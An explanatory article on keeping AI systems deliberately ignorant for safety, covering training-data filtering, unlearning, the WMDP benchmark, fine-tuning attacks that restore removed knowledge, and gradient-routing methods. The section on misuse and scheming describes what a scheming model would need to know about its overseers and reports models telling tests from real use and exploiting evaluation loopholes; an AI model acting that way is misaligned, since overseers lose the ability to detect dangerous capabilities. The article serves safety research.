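# Keeping AI systems deliberately ignorant as a safety strategy

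## What it means to keep an AI system ignorant

In AI safety, deliberate ignorance means withholding information from an AI system to make it safer. A developer who worries that a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon might delete certain virology papers from the text the chatbot learns from. Developers might also withhold descriptions of safety tests from a model if they worry it will cheat on them. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

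Two better-known safeguards leave the model's knowledge intact. In refusal training, developers teach a model to turn down harmful requests even though it knows the answers. In output screening, a separate program checks what the model writes and blocks dangerous answers before the user sees them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses both and concedes that they "don’t change the knowledge stored in the underlying model". A user can therefore try to get at that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that such attacks succeed less often than they used to but still at a relatively high rate.

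A model kept ignorant of dangerous information would have none to reveal. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to be much help to a bomber even if it never refuses a request.

Defining exactly when a model is ignorant takes care, partly because researchers have used "unlearning" to mean several different things. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal, which targets the influence of training data on the model's parameters, from suppression, which targets the model's outputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term, has a stricter criterion. If D is the full training data and F is the part the model should not have learned, unlearning succeeds to the extent that the altered model resembles one trained from the start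 on D ∖ F, meaning everything in D except F. Refusal fails this test because a model that had never seen F would guess or answer incorrectly, and would have no particular reason to decline.

The criterion suits privacy better than safety. Unlearning research began with privacy, where the issue is whether someone's records left a trace in the model. But if a model can work out a dangerous procedure from the rest of D, then a model trained on D ∖ F meets the criterion and is still dangerous. Choosing the right F therefore matters as much as removing it thoroughly.

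A model that lacks information can also look the same from outside as one that has it but doesn't output it. In *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), researchers tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. They located the internal features tied to a "forgotten" class of image and used them to steer the network. For most of the methods, much of the forgotten information came back. Image classifiers are far simpler than language models, so the recovery rates may not carry over, but the result is a good reason not to take a model's wrong answers as proof that it lacks the information.

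### How information reaches a language model

A language model consists mainly of its weights (or parameters), a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers gather and clean this data beforehand, and they already remove a lot of it, such as duplicates and private information. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues, so developers don't repeat it lightly to add knowledge that was left out or remove knowledge that slipped through.

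The next stage is fine-tuning, in which developers train the existing model further on a smaller set of examples to make it follow instructions or specialise in a field such as radiology. Refusal training happens at this stage. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it can add knowledge as well as shape behaviour, and a developer may continue fine-tuning a model long after release to keep it current.

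The remaining ways to give a model information don't change its weights. A model can use anything in its prompt, which is the text it receives when it is used, such as a user's question, a pasted article, or the files of a software project. With tools such as web search, the software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the prompt, where the model processes them like any other text. Every copy of the weights contains the knowledge gained in training, but information from a prompt or a search is available only while the text remains in the prompt.

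Each method of deliberate ignorance works at some point along this path.

| Point on the path | What the model gains there | How a developer can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The raw material for its general knowledge | Data filtering removes chosen documents, or parts of them |
| Pretraining | General knowledge, stored in the weights | Special training confines chosen knowledge to a part of the weights that the developer can remove |
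| Late pretraining and fine-tuning | Skills, habits, specialist knowledge | Unlearning alters the weights; false documents put wrong facts in place of dangerous ones |
| Prompt | Facts about the task at hand | Redaction masks parts of the input; compartmentalisation gives each agent only its share |
| Tools | Whatever the tool can reach | Limits on searches, databases and files |

Developers of large models already filter some dangerous information out of training data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested similar filtering at Anthropic for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

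Information kept out of an AI system at one stage can still enter at a later one. For example, a model that never saw a virology paper in training can still read one in its prompt. Claims about ignorance are often wrong because they overlook this. "The model does not know X" may mean that its weights hold no trace of X, or that the whole system, including its search engine and files, cannot access X. The second claim is much stronger, and filtering the training data does not establish it.

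### Misuse and scheming

What a developer should withhold depends on who would use it. In misuse, a person sets out to cause harm with the AI system's help, and the knowledge they need is specialised and technical. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) worked with subject experts to identify what an attacker would need at each stage of an attack. A biological attacker starts with an idea, then designs, builds, tests and releases an agent. A cyberattacker gathers information about the target, finds and exploits a weakness, and keeps control of the machine unnoticed. A chemical attacker obtains materials, makes and purifies the compound, moves it undetected and deploys it.

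Much of the worry is about novices. An expert in virology learns little about the subject from a chatbot, while someone with basic scientific training might get past obstacles that would otherwise stop them. Attackers also need more than facts. Li and colleagues point out that a model may have plenty of relevant knowledge and still lack the reasoning to put it together in the right sequence. This limitation was more reassuring in 2024 than it is now, because models have become better at reasoning.

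In scheming, an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate, without any malicious human involved. To do this, it needs information about its own situation rather than, say, a recipe for a pathogen: that it is an AI under supervision, what its overseers look for, which of its actions they can see, and above all whether the present task is a test. Current models can already work out some of this. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

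Withholding knowledge that people could misuse differs from withholding knowledge that a model could use to scheme. Instructions for enhancing a virus sit in a fairly small technical literature, which a developer can at least try to identify. Facts about how people test and monitor AI appear in research papers, news stories and online discussion, and a capable model may infer much of the rest from the task it is given. In misuse, the one trying to recover the missing knowledge is a person who can prompt the model and perhaps has its weights, while in scheming it is the model itself, using whatever tools its developers have given it.

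### Why open weights sharpen the question

Companies such as Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers. Every request passes through those servers, so the company can screen outputs, close accounts and repair safeguards that fail. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. They can then run it without screening or monitoring, and fine-tune it until it stops refusing requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, reviewed earlier attempts to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning and concluded that several hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo them. The developer also cannot recall copies that other people have stored.

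When a developer releases a model's weights, users can run the model without the developer's output screening and remove its refusals with a little training. But the model still lacks any knowledge missing from its weights, and a user who wants to add it needs data, skill and computing power. The model's tamper resistance is a measure of how much of each the user needs.

Li and colleagues, early advocates of the strategy, proposed unlearning chiefly for closed models, where the company can apply it just before deploying the model. They said their work did not address relearning (the recovery of removed knowledge through further training) in open models. But a thief who copied a closed model's weights could use it much like an open-weight model, without its safeguards, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. They also put the best open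 models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a capability that companies guard with filters today will probably be available for download fairly soon.

### How researchers measure ignorance

An experiment needs a forget set, the material the model should not know, and a retain set, the material it should still know. Li and colleagues used a collection of research papers as the forget set for biology and ordinary encyclopaedia text as the retain set. The researchers then want low scores on an exam about the forget set's subject and unchanged scores on exams about everything else.

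Researchers usually test models for dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues built. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the set cost more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Before any unlearning, three open models of the period scored between 64% and 75% on the biology questions and between 44% and 52% on cybersecurity.

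As the word "proxy" in its name indicates, WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge indirectly, because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself help weapon builders. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels: green for general science, yellow for expert topics such as reconstructing viruses from genetic material, and red for actual weapons instructions. WMDP tests only the yellow level. Its questions cover precursors to the dangerous knowledge, closely related topics and components of it, on the theory that a model without the yellow knowledge will also lack much of the red. Experts removed questions they considered sensitive, and lawyers checked the rest against US export rules. Using proxies also allowed EleutherAI to be fairly open about its data and results, because the knowledge it was filtering was not itself unsafe.

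Li and colleagues could check whether the proxy tracks what it stands in for, because they had held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They gave these to one model before and after unlearning, and both times its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public questions. This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers one model and one method, and with 122 questions the margin of error is several percentage points either way. The private questions were also written through the same process as the public ones, so accuracy on the two sets would be likely to change together.

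The multiple-choice format also makes scores hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, with no knowledge of biology. They made two stricter versions of the test. One keeps only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The other, with 1,076 questions, hides the list of options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. On the original test, where picking the longest answer often works, a model with good exam skills but no knowledge of virology should score somewhat above 25%, so a score of exactly 25% may mean that the removal has disrupted the model's handling of the whole subject.

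A test score measures only what the model can recall when asked. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, but they warn against reading a high score as proof of danger. To detect knowledge that the model's answers don't reveal, they also trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the right answers from the model's internal activity. Another check is to retrain the model and repeat the test. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) does this with WMDP, counting low accuracy after unlearning as removal and using accuracy after retraining to check whether the knowledge has returned.

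To test whether a model keeps the knowledge it should, researchers mostly use MMLU, a general exam across 57 subjects. O'Brien and colleagues had to split it up. They scored 53 subjects with no biology as one group and school and college biology as another, and they left out virology because it overlapped too much with WMDP, the exam for dangerous knowledge. That decision is reasonable, but nobody can measure the loss of legitimate virology separately when both exams cover the same ground.

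### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement about deliberate ignorance is over whether the system stays ignorant. Someone may fine-tune the knowledge back in, or the system may look it up. Advocates and critics differ on how useful it is just to delay this.

Proposals for keeping AI systems ignorant also differ in how they handle the loss of useful knowledge. Dual-use knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses, so removing it also affects honest users. Removing offensive cybersecurity knowledge, for example, may hurt the people defending a network as much as those attacking it. Li and colleagues were unsure enough about this tradeoff that they did not try to unlearn chemistry. They suggested giving vetted users the unrestricted model, while EleutherAI suggests a database of dual-use knowledge that only trusted users' sessions can access. Anthropic calls filtering a blunt instrument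 because it produces a single model with the same fixed capabilities for everyone.

The other dispute is about dangers that ignorance can hide. A model that cannot recognise a dangerous procedure cannot warn anyone about it, and may unknowingly help with part of it. A low exam score may also reassure the model's overseers even though it could find the answer with a single search.

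## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data is the surest way to keep a model ignorant of something, and it has an advantage over later safeguards. Pretraining gives a model whatever knowledge is in the text, harmful or not, and later training mostly changes how the model uses it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the pretrained model has it. If the model never learned certain facts, an attacker who gets past its refusals still won't get them from it. The attacker would have to supply those facts, and someone who already has them needs the model less.

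In *Deep Ignorance*, further training taught the filtered models part of what they lacked. Stephen Casper, a joint first author, claimed more than the study supports when the University of Oxford (2025) announced it, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

The argument also applies to closed models. Screening a model's outputs will always miss some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a model still can't do something dangerous after people have tried hard to train it to, that is good evidence that it lacks the capability and isn't just failing to show it.

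Filtering works better on facts than on behavior. Two other teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on one of these models, a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Filtering had made it only slightly harder to fine-tune into obeying harmful requests, and a prompt full of examples of obedience worked better on it than on the unfiltered version. Based on results from small models, they hypothesize that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas rudeness or a willingness to comply doesn't depend on any particular facts.

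### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues had about 410 million web documents to filter, too many to check each one with a capable language model. They therefore began with a keyword search, which takes very little compute, and used a classifier only on the documents it flagged.

To build the keyword list, the researchers took 15,231 of the papers in WMDP's forget set for biology. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted the technical terms from each paper, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in general biology papers. Some of the 6,178 remaining terms are predictable, such as "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola), but the list also includes "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies". The search flagged any document with two or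 more of the terms, which left about 92% of the pretraining documents unflagged.

On a set of labelled documents, the list caught 98% of those it was supposed to catch, but it also flagged many harmless ones, so only 58% of its flags were correct. When the researchers added ordinary web pages to the test, that figure fell to 44%.

The researchers used the classifier to let harmless documents back in. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled examples. Almost all the documents that experts had labelled were scientific papers, but dangerous knowledge can also appear in a lecture or an exam. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite the papers as lectures and exams, and added the results to the examples. They also set the classifier to reject a document if any part of it received more than about a 1% probability of being dangerous.

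Despite its name, the strong filter is the simpler of the two main filters. It uses only the keyword list and deletes every document flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% of those for annealing, a final phase with extra scientific and instructional text. The weak filter treats the main part of pretraining the same way but adds the classifier for the annealing documents, where it removed 4.96%.

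Filtering added little to the cost of training. Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The most thorough version of the pipeline, which ran the classifier in both phases, took another 2.62 × 10²⁰:

2.62 × 10²⁰ / 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.83%

About half of that went to generating examples to train the classifier. This amount doesn't depend on the size of the model the developer then trains, so the percentage should be lower for larger models.

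The researchers didn't measure the filters' accuracy on the real training data, because that would have meant labelling a great many documents by hand, but they looked at random samples of what the weak filter had removed from the annealing data. Many were papers on medicine and virology, including a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease and a study of hepatitis B patients. Others had nothing to do with biology, such as a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering. Both the keyword list and the classifier had flagged all of these documents, so even the more careful filter was rather imprecise.

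### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on the unfiltered data and the others on the filtered data. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), with the filtered data topped up to reach that total. The researchers kept the architecture and training settings the same, so any large difference between the models should come from the filtering. The unfiltered model was weak for its size because the researchers stopped training once it could answer about half of the WMDP biology questions.

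The researchers also had to change the test. The unfiltered model scored 53% on the WMDP biology questions, only seven points above the 46% that comes from always choosing the longest answer, so its score alone was weak evidence of how much biology it knew. To see how common such shortcuts were, they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. Each model chose correctly at least half the time, and all three were right on 405 questions, nearly a third of the test. The unfiltered model scored 73% on those questions and 43% on the rest.

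The model with the strong filter scored 40% on the full test, but it probably got some of those answers by using shortcuts in the questions rather than from knowledge. It scored 49% on the questions with shortcuts and 35% on the others. The researchers therefore relied on their two stricter versions of the test.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, shortcuts removed (chance 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
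| WMDP biology, options hidden (chance 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag, everyday common sense | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

EleutherAI's post describes the filtered models as close to random chance on biology, which is true only when the answer options are hidden. With the options visible, the models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. They might have been ruling out wrong answers with general biology, using shortcuts the researchers hadn't found, or drawing on knowledge the filter had missed. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. With 868 questions, the gap between the two filters on this test is too small to mean much.

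Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain why the filtered models did badly, though they may have seen fewer exam questions about biology. The researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both improved by about two points on the biology questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

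The general scores hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by almost nothing. The model trained with the weak filter gained seven points on LAMBADA, which is odd because deleting virology papers shouldn't help a model finish passages of ordinary prose. The gain may come from the replacement documents or from chance differences between training runs. It accounts for nearly all of the apparent improvement in that model's average.

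O'Brien and colleagues wrote in EleutherAI's post that they were surprised that deleting almost a tenth of the data did so little harm. They came to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. This seems right for general ability, but none of the general tests in the table would show whether a model had become worse at, for example, immunology. They acknowledge in the paper that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't catch.

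### Training the knowledge back in

The more important test for an open-weight model is whether someone can deliberately restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to do this by fine-tuning their models on WMDP's forget set. The attack was demanding because the set includes the papers that WMDP's biology questions came from. They went through the set twice, for a total of 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The longest attack on a comparable safeguard they found in earlier research ran for 3,000 steps, and most ran for far fewer.

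The filtered models' scores rose but never reached those of the original unfiltered model. For comparison, the researchers protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Before any attack, this model's biology scores were about as low as those of the filtered models. A small amount of fine-tuning returned them to their level without protection.

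Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text also undid the circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. Businesses often fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could remove circuit breaking by accident.

Filtering was less effective than circuit breaking at keeping scores low when the prompt included 16 solved questions. Attacks that directly altered the filtered models' internal activity raised their scores when the answer options were visible, but not when they were hidden. The two methods worked well together, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also protected it against prompts with solved questions.

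Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of earlier safeguards, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that it isn't in absolute terms. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They hope the need for good data will hold attackers back. Even the harmless WMDP material was expensive to make, and a collection of dangerous material would take more expertise to put together. This hope is reasonable when the attackers are novices, but less reassuring when they have training in the field, since the papers in the forget set come from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research.

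Later evidence on durability is less favourable. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this filter would cost under $100 for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien (2026) now worries that the original paper "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". Filtering also did little to stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt.

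### How Anthropic chose a classifier

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). It covered more kinds of weapon and focused more on the choice of classifier.

| Classifier | How it judges a document | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | Looks for names on a list of hazardous items | Lowest |
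| FastText | Scores words and pairs of words, using labelled examples | Very low |
| Fine-tuned small model | Has learned from labelled harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Applies written rules about what counts as harmful | High |
| Holdout loss | Checks whether a model specialised in harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High |

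Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote the harmful documents by answering questions from WMDP, and ordinary Claude wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of documents it flags that are actually harmful, and has a maximum of 1. Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned small model at 0.94.

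Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole pretraining collection would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model for the full scan and tried adding Claude as a second step. This combination was the worst of the three filters they compared. Models trained on its output scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small model alone lowered the scores, and adding name matching to it made no consistent difference.

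Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. An answer to a WMDP question is short and stays on topic, while a web page may mix a hazardous detail with pages of other material. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in written rules and easier for a classifier to learn from examples. The experiment doesn't establish which explanation is right, but a developer shouldn't choose a filter by its score on artificial text alone. The only reliable check here was to train a model on the filtered data and test it, which is expensive.

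With the small model as the filter, accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic's headline figure is a reduction of 33%, which counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Subtracting the guessing score is sensible, but the drop is only 2.9 points, and two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. The unfiltered model also showed little knowledge to begin with, scoring less than nine points above guessing. The same calculation gives 46% for O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter on the original WMDP biology test, starting from a model that knew more. The two tests cover different subjects, so the comparison is rough.

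The filter seems to have done little damage to the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues tried several cut-offs for removing a document. At the one they chose, they found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or the natural sciences, although the mathematics results varied erratically between cut-offs. Stricter cut-offs mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target. Since the same tests guided the choice of filter and cut-off, the published result may make the filter look slightly better than it is.

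Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to future research, so their experiment supports filtering as a way to reduce what a model knows but gives no evidence about how long the reduction lasts. Anthropic has since become more doubtful about filtering.

### Removing words instead of documents

Both of these projects accepted or rejected whole documents. But a medical paper contains plenty of ordinary English, and an encyclopaedia article about a city may have two sentences on an epidemic. A filter for whole documents must either delete the city article or let those two sentences through. Models can learn even from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English web pages, picked up some French from the phrases quoted in them.

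Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving neighbouring subjects such as biology. Only about 23% of their training documents had no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine, so deleting the documents would also have discarded the non-medical half.

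Researchers have tried two ways of withholding medical tokens from a model during pretraining, when the model predicts each token from those before it and training adjusts its weights to reduce the prediction error, called the loss. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the text but their errors don't count, so the model uses "catheter" as context for the next word without learning to predict "catheter" itself. With removal, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token, and the error on the placeholder doesn't count either. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but it may let the model learn something about medical words from the words around them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

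The method needs a label for every token in the training data, and nobody has such labels to hand. Rathi and Radford produced them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. The process went as follows:

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and had Claude write a description of each feature.
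2. Claude sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical, which left about 600 reliable medical features.
3. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Requiring two reduced the number of mistakes from vague features such as "references to health and medical information".
4. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", the label then covers the whole phrase.

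Running a model with nine billion parameters over all the training data would again have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample this way and used it to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier reads text in both directions, because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" means a disease or a computer program. It has 224 million parameters, and medical papers made up half of its pretraining data. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on web pages, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT, the larger general-purpose model that O'Brien and colleagues had used for whole documents.

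Rathi and Radford filtered different shares of the training text, from 3% to 50%, for a set of models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

#### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Their most striking result is a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 times. This compares the computing power needed to train two models that are equally bad at medicine, as measured by their loss on medical text. If the model trained on filtered data needs C_f to reach that loss and the model trained on unfiltered data needs C_b, the slowdown is C_f / C_b.

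The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, an ordinary model could match the one trained with token removal after less than 1/7,000 of the training computation, and the one trained with document filtering after about 1/30.

These figures are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in step with the size of the model, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold difference in computation therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in model size. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal performed roughly like an ordinary model of 20 million parameters. With document filtering, it performed like one of about 330 million.

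The 7,000-fold figure describes how slowly a model learns medicine from text that has had the medicine taken out. An attacker would use medical text, so the figure is not an estimate of the computing power needed to restore the knowledge. It is also based on loss, which the filter interferes with during training, so the exam results are a useful check. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities held up, apart from a slight fall in biology under token filtering. They also gave much worse answers to health questions, though they could still learn to refuse them.

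#### Filtering compared with unlearning

To measure durability directly, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They did the same with a model that was trained on unfiltered data and then put through RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. RMU trains a model to produce meaningless internal activity when it processes text from the forget set.

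RMU initially had a much larger effect than filtering, with a loss on medical text about three times that of the model with token removal. Most of this effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, whereas the filtered models recovered gradually. At 1.8 billion parameters, full recovery took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and one and a half times as many after document filtering.

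This last number is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents and found the resulting models more than ten times as resistant as the alternatives. The studies differ in several ways that could matter. *Deep Ignorance* used virology exam questions, while the other study measured how well models predicted medical text, a much broader field that includes a lot of general scientific prose. The models and the rival safeguards were also different. Still, the advantage of document filtering over unlearning may be smaller than *Deep Ignorance* suggests, at least for a subject as large as medicine.

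#### Mistakes, timing and scale

Rathi and Radford also corrupted some of their classifier's labels to find out how much mistakes matter. When the labels were good to begin with, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove far more text. The classifier will then catch nearly all the forbidden material along with some harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. This may be why O'Brien and colleagues' crude keyword list worked. However, the model loses some ability in every subject, and that loss grows with the amount of text removed.

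The effect of filtering also depends on when it starts. When Rathi and Radford began filtering only after 40% of training, the effect was about ten times weaker. A developer who filters only the last part of the data to save money would therefore lose most of the benefit. A developer could instead filter from the start, then add the missing subject near the end to make a second, unrestricted model for trusted users without training it from scratch.

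Filtering had more effect on larger models, across a range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Both filtered and unfiltered models improved with size, but the filtered ones improved more slowly at medicine, so they fell further behind. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same pattern in models that work with proteins instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models could predict the effects of mutations. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the filtered models gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

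This is encouraging, but the leading models are far larger than any of these, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or work out the missing knowledge from what it does know. A reader replying to O'Brien gave the example of a model that has never seen instructions for a bomb but understands physics and chemistry. Someone could ask it for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second. The more general science a developer leaves in the training data, the more likely it is that a good enough reasoner could answer, and exams that test recall of facts wouldn't reveal this.

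## Storing dangerous knowledge where it can be switched off

Some people have good reasons to want the knowledge that a filter removes. A vaccine laboratory needs a model that knows virology, but a company that filtered virology out of its training data would have to train another model to supply one. With four sensitive subjects, customers could need any of 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and no company will pretrain its best model 16 times. Rathi and Radford's shortcut of adding a missing subject near the end of training would avoid most of the repeated training, but the company would still have to run a separate model for each combination.

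Several teams have therefore tried to train one model on everything while keeping each dangerous subject in its own small part of the weights. The company could switch that part on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates the need with a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, or someone who wants a virus to evade immunity. The right response depends on who is asking, which the wording doesn't reveal.

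### Gradient routing

Ordinary training spreads knowledge about viruses through the whole network. For each parameter, the training software calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. It then adjusts every parameter to reduce the loss, whatever the text was about.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, adjusted different parts of a network depending on the subject of the training text. Each piece of training data has a label that determines a mask, a set of multipliers for the gradients. Parts of the network with a multiplier of 1 learn from the text as normal, while parts with a multiplier of 0 learn nothing from it. The whole network still takes part in the prediction.

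To remove a capability, the researchers add neurons to some layers and train the model from scratch, using the masks to direct what it learns from the labelled text into the added neurons. They then delete those neurons and train the model briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

The first test used a small model trained on children's stories and aimed to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. When every such story had a label, filtering held up best against retraining. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, but the model also became worse at the other stories.

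The result with missing labels is the main reason for interest in the method. If a filter misses a forest story, the whole network learns from it. Cloud and colleagues attribute routing's advantage to an effect they call absorption. The labelled stories make the new neurons good at predicting text about forests. When an unlabelled forest story comes up, those neurons are active and already predict much of it, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the internal state, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension.

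Their largest language model, with 700 million parameters, gave a less clear result. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology papers, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. Biology showed the expected larger increase only after some repair training on web pages, followed by retraining on two of the biology papers. The loss was then 0.18 higher than before on biology and 0.03 higher on web pages. Some knowledge of virology was evidently concentrated in the chosen neurons, but deleting them had only a small lasting effect.

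### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter. The original masks covered only some layers, and they also blocked signals that other parameters needed in order to learn. Selective gradient masking calculates all the gradients as usual and applies the mask at the last moment, when each parameter changes. In simplified form:

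new value = old value − η × m × g

Here g is the parameter's gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The mask m is 0 if the text is labeled "dangerous" and the parameter belongs to the general part of the network, and 1 otherwise.

The main test used biology in the English Wikipedia as a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. The model had 254 million parameters and trained on 3.7 billion tokens, 3.7% of them from articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled as biology. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads (units that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology.

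The biology articles updated only the reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles might contain biology that the classifier had missed, so the model trained on them as usual, updating every parameter.

They compared this with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They expressed the results as a compute penalty. If an ordinary model could have done equally well with 30% less computation, the penalty is 30%.

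| Articles in the test | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (a high penalty is the aim) | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | about 5% |

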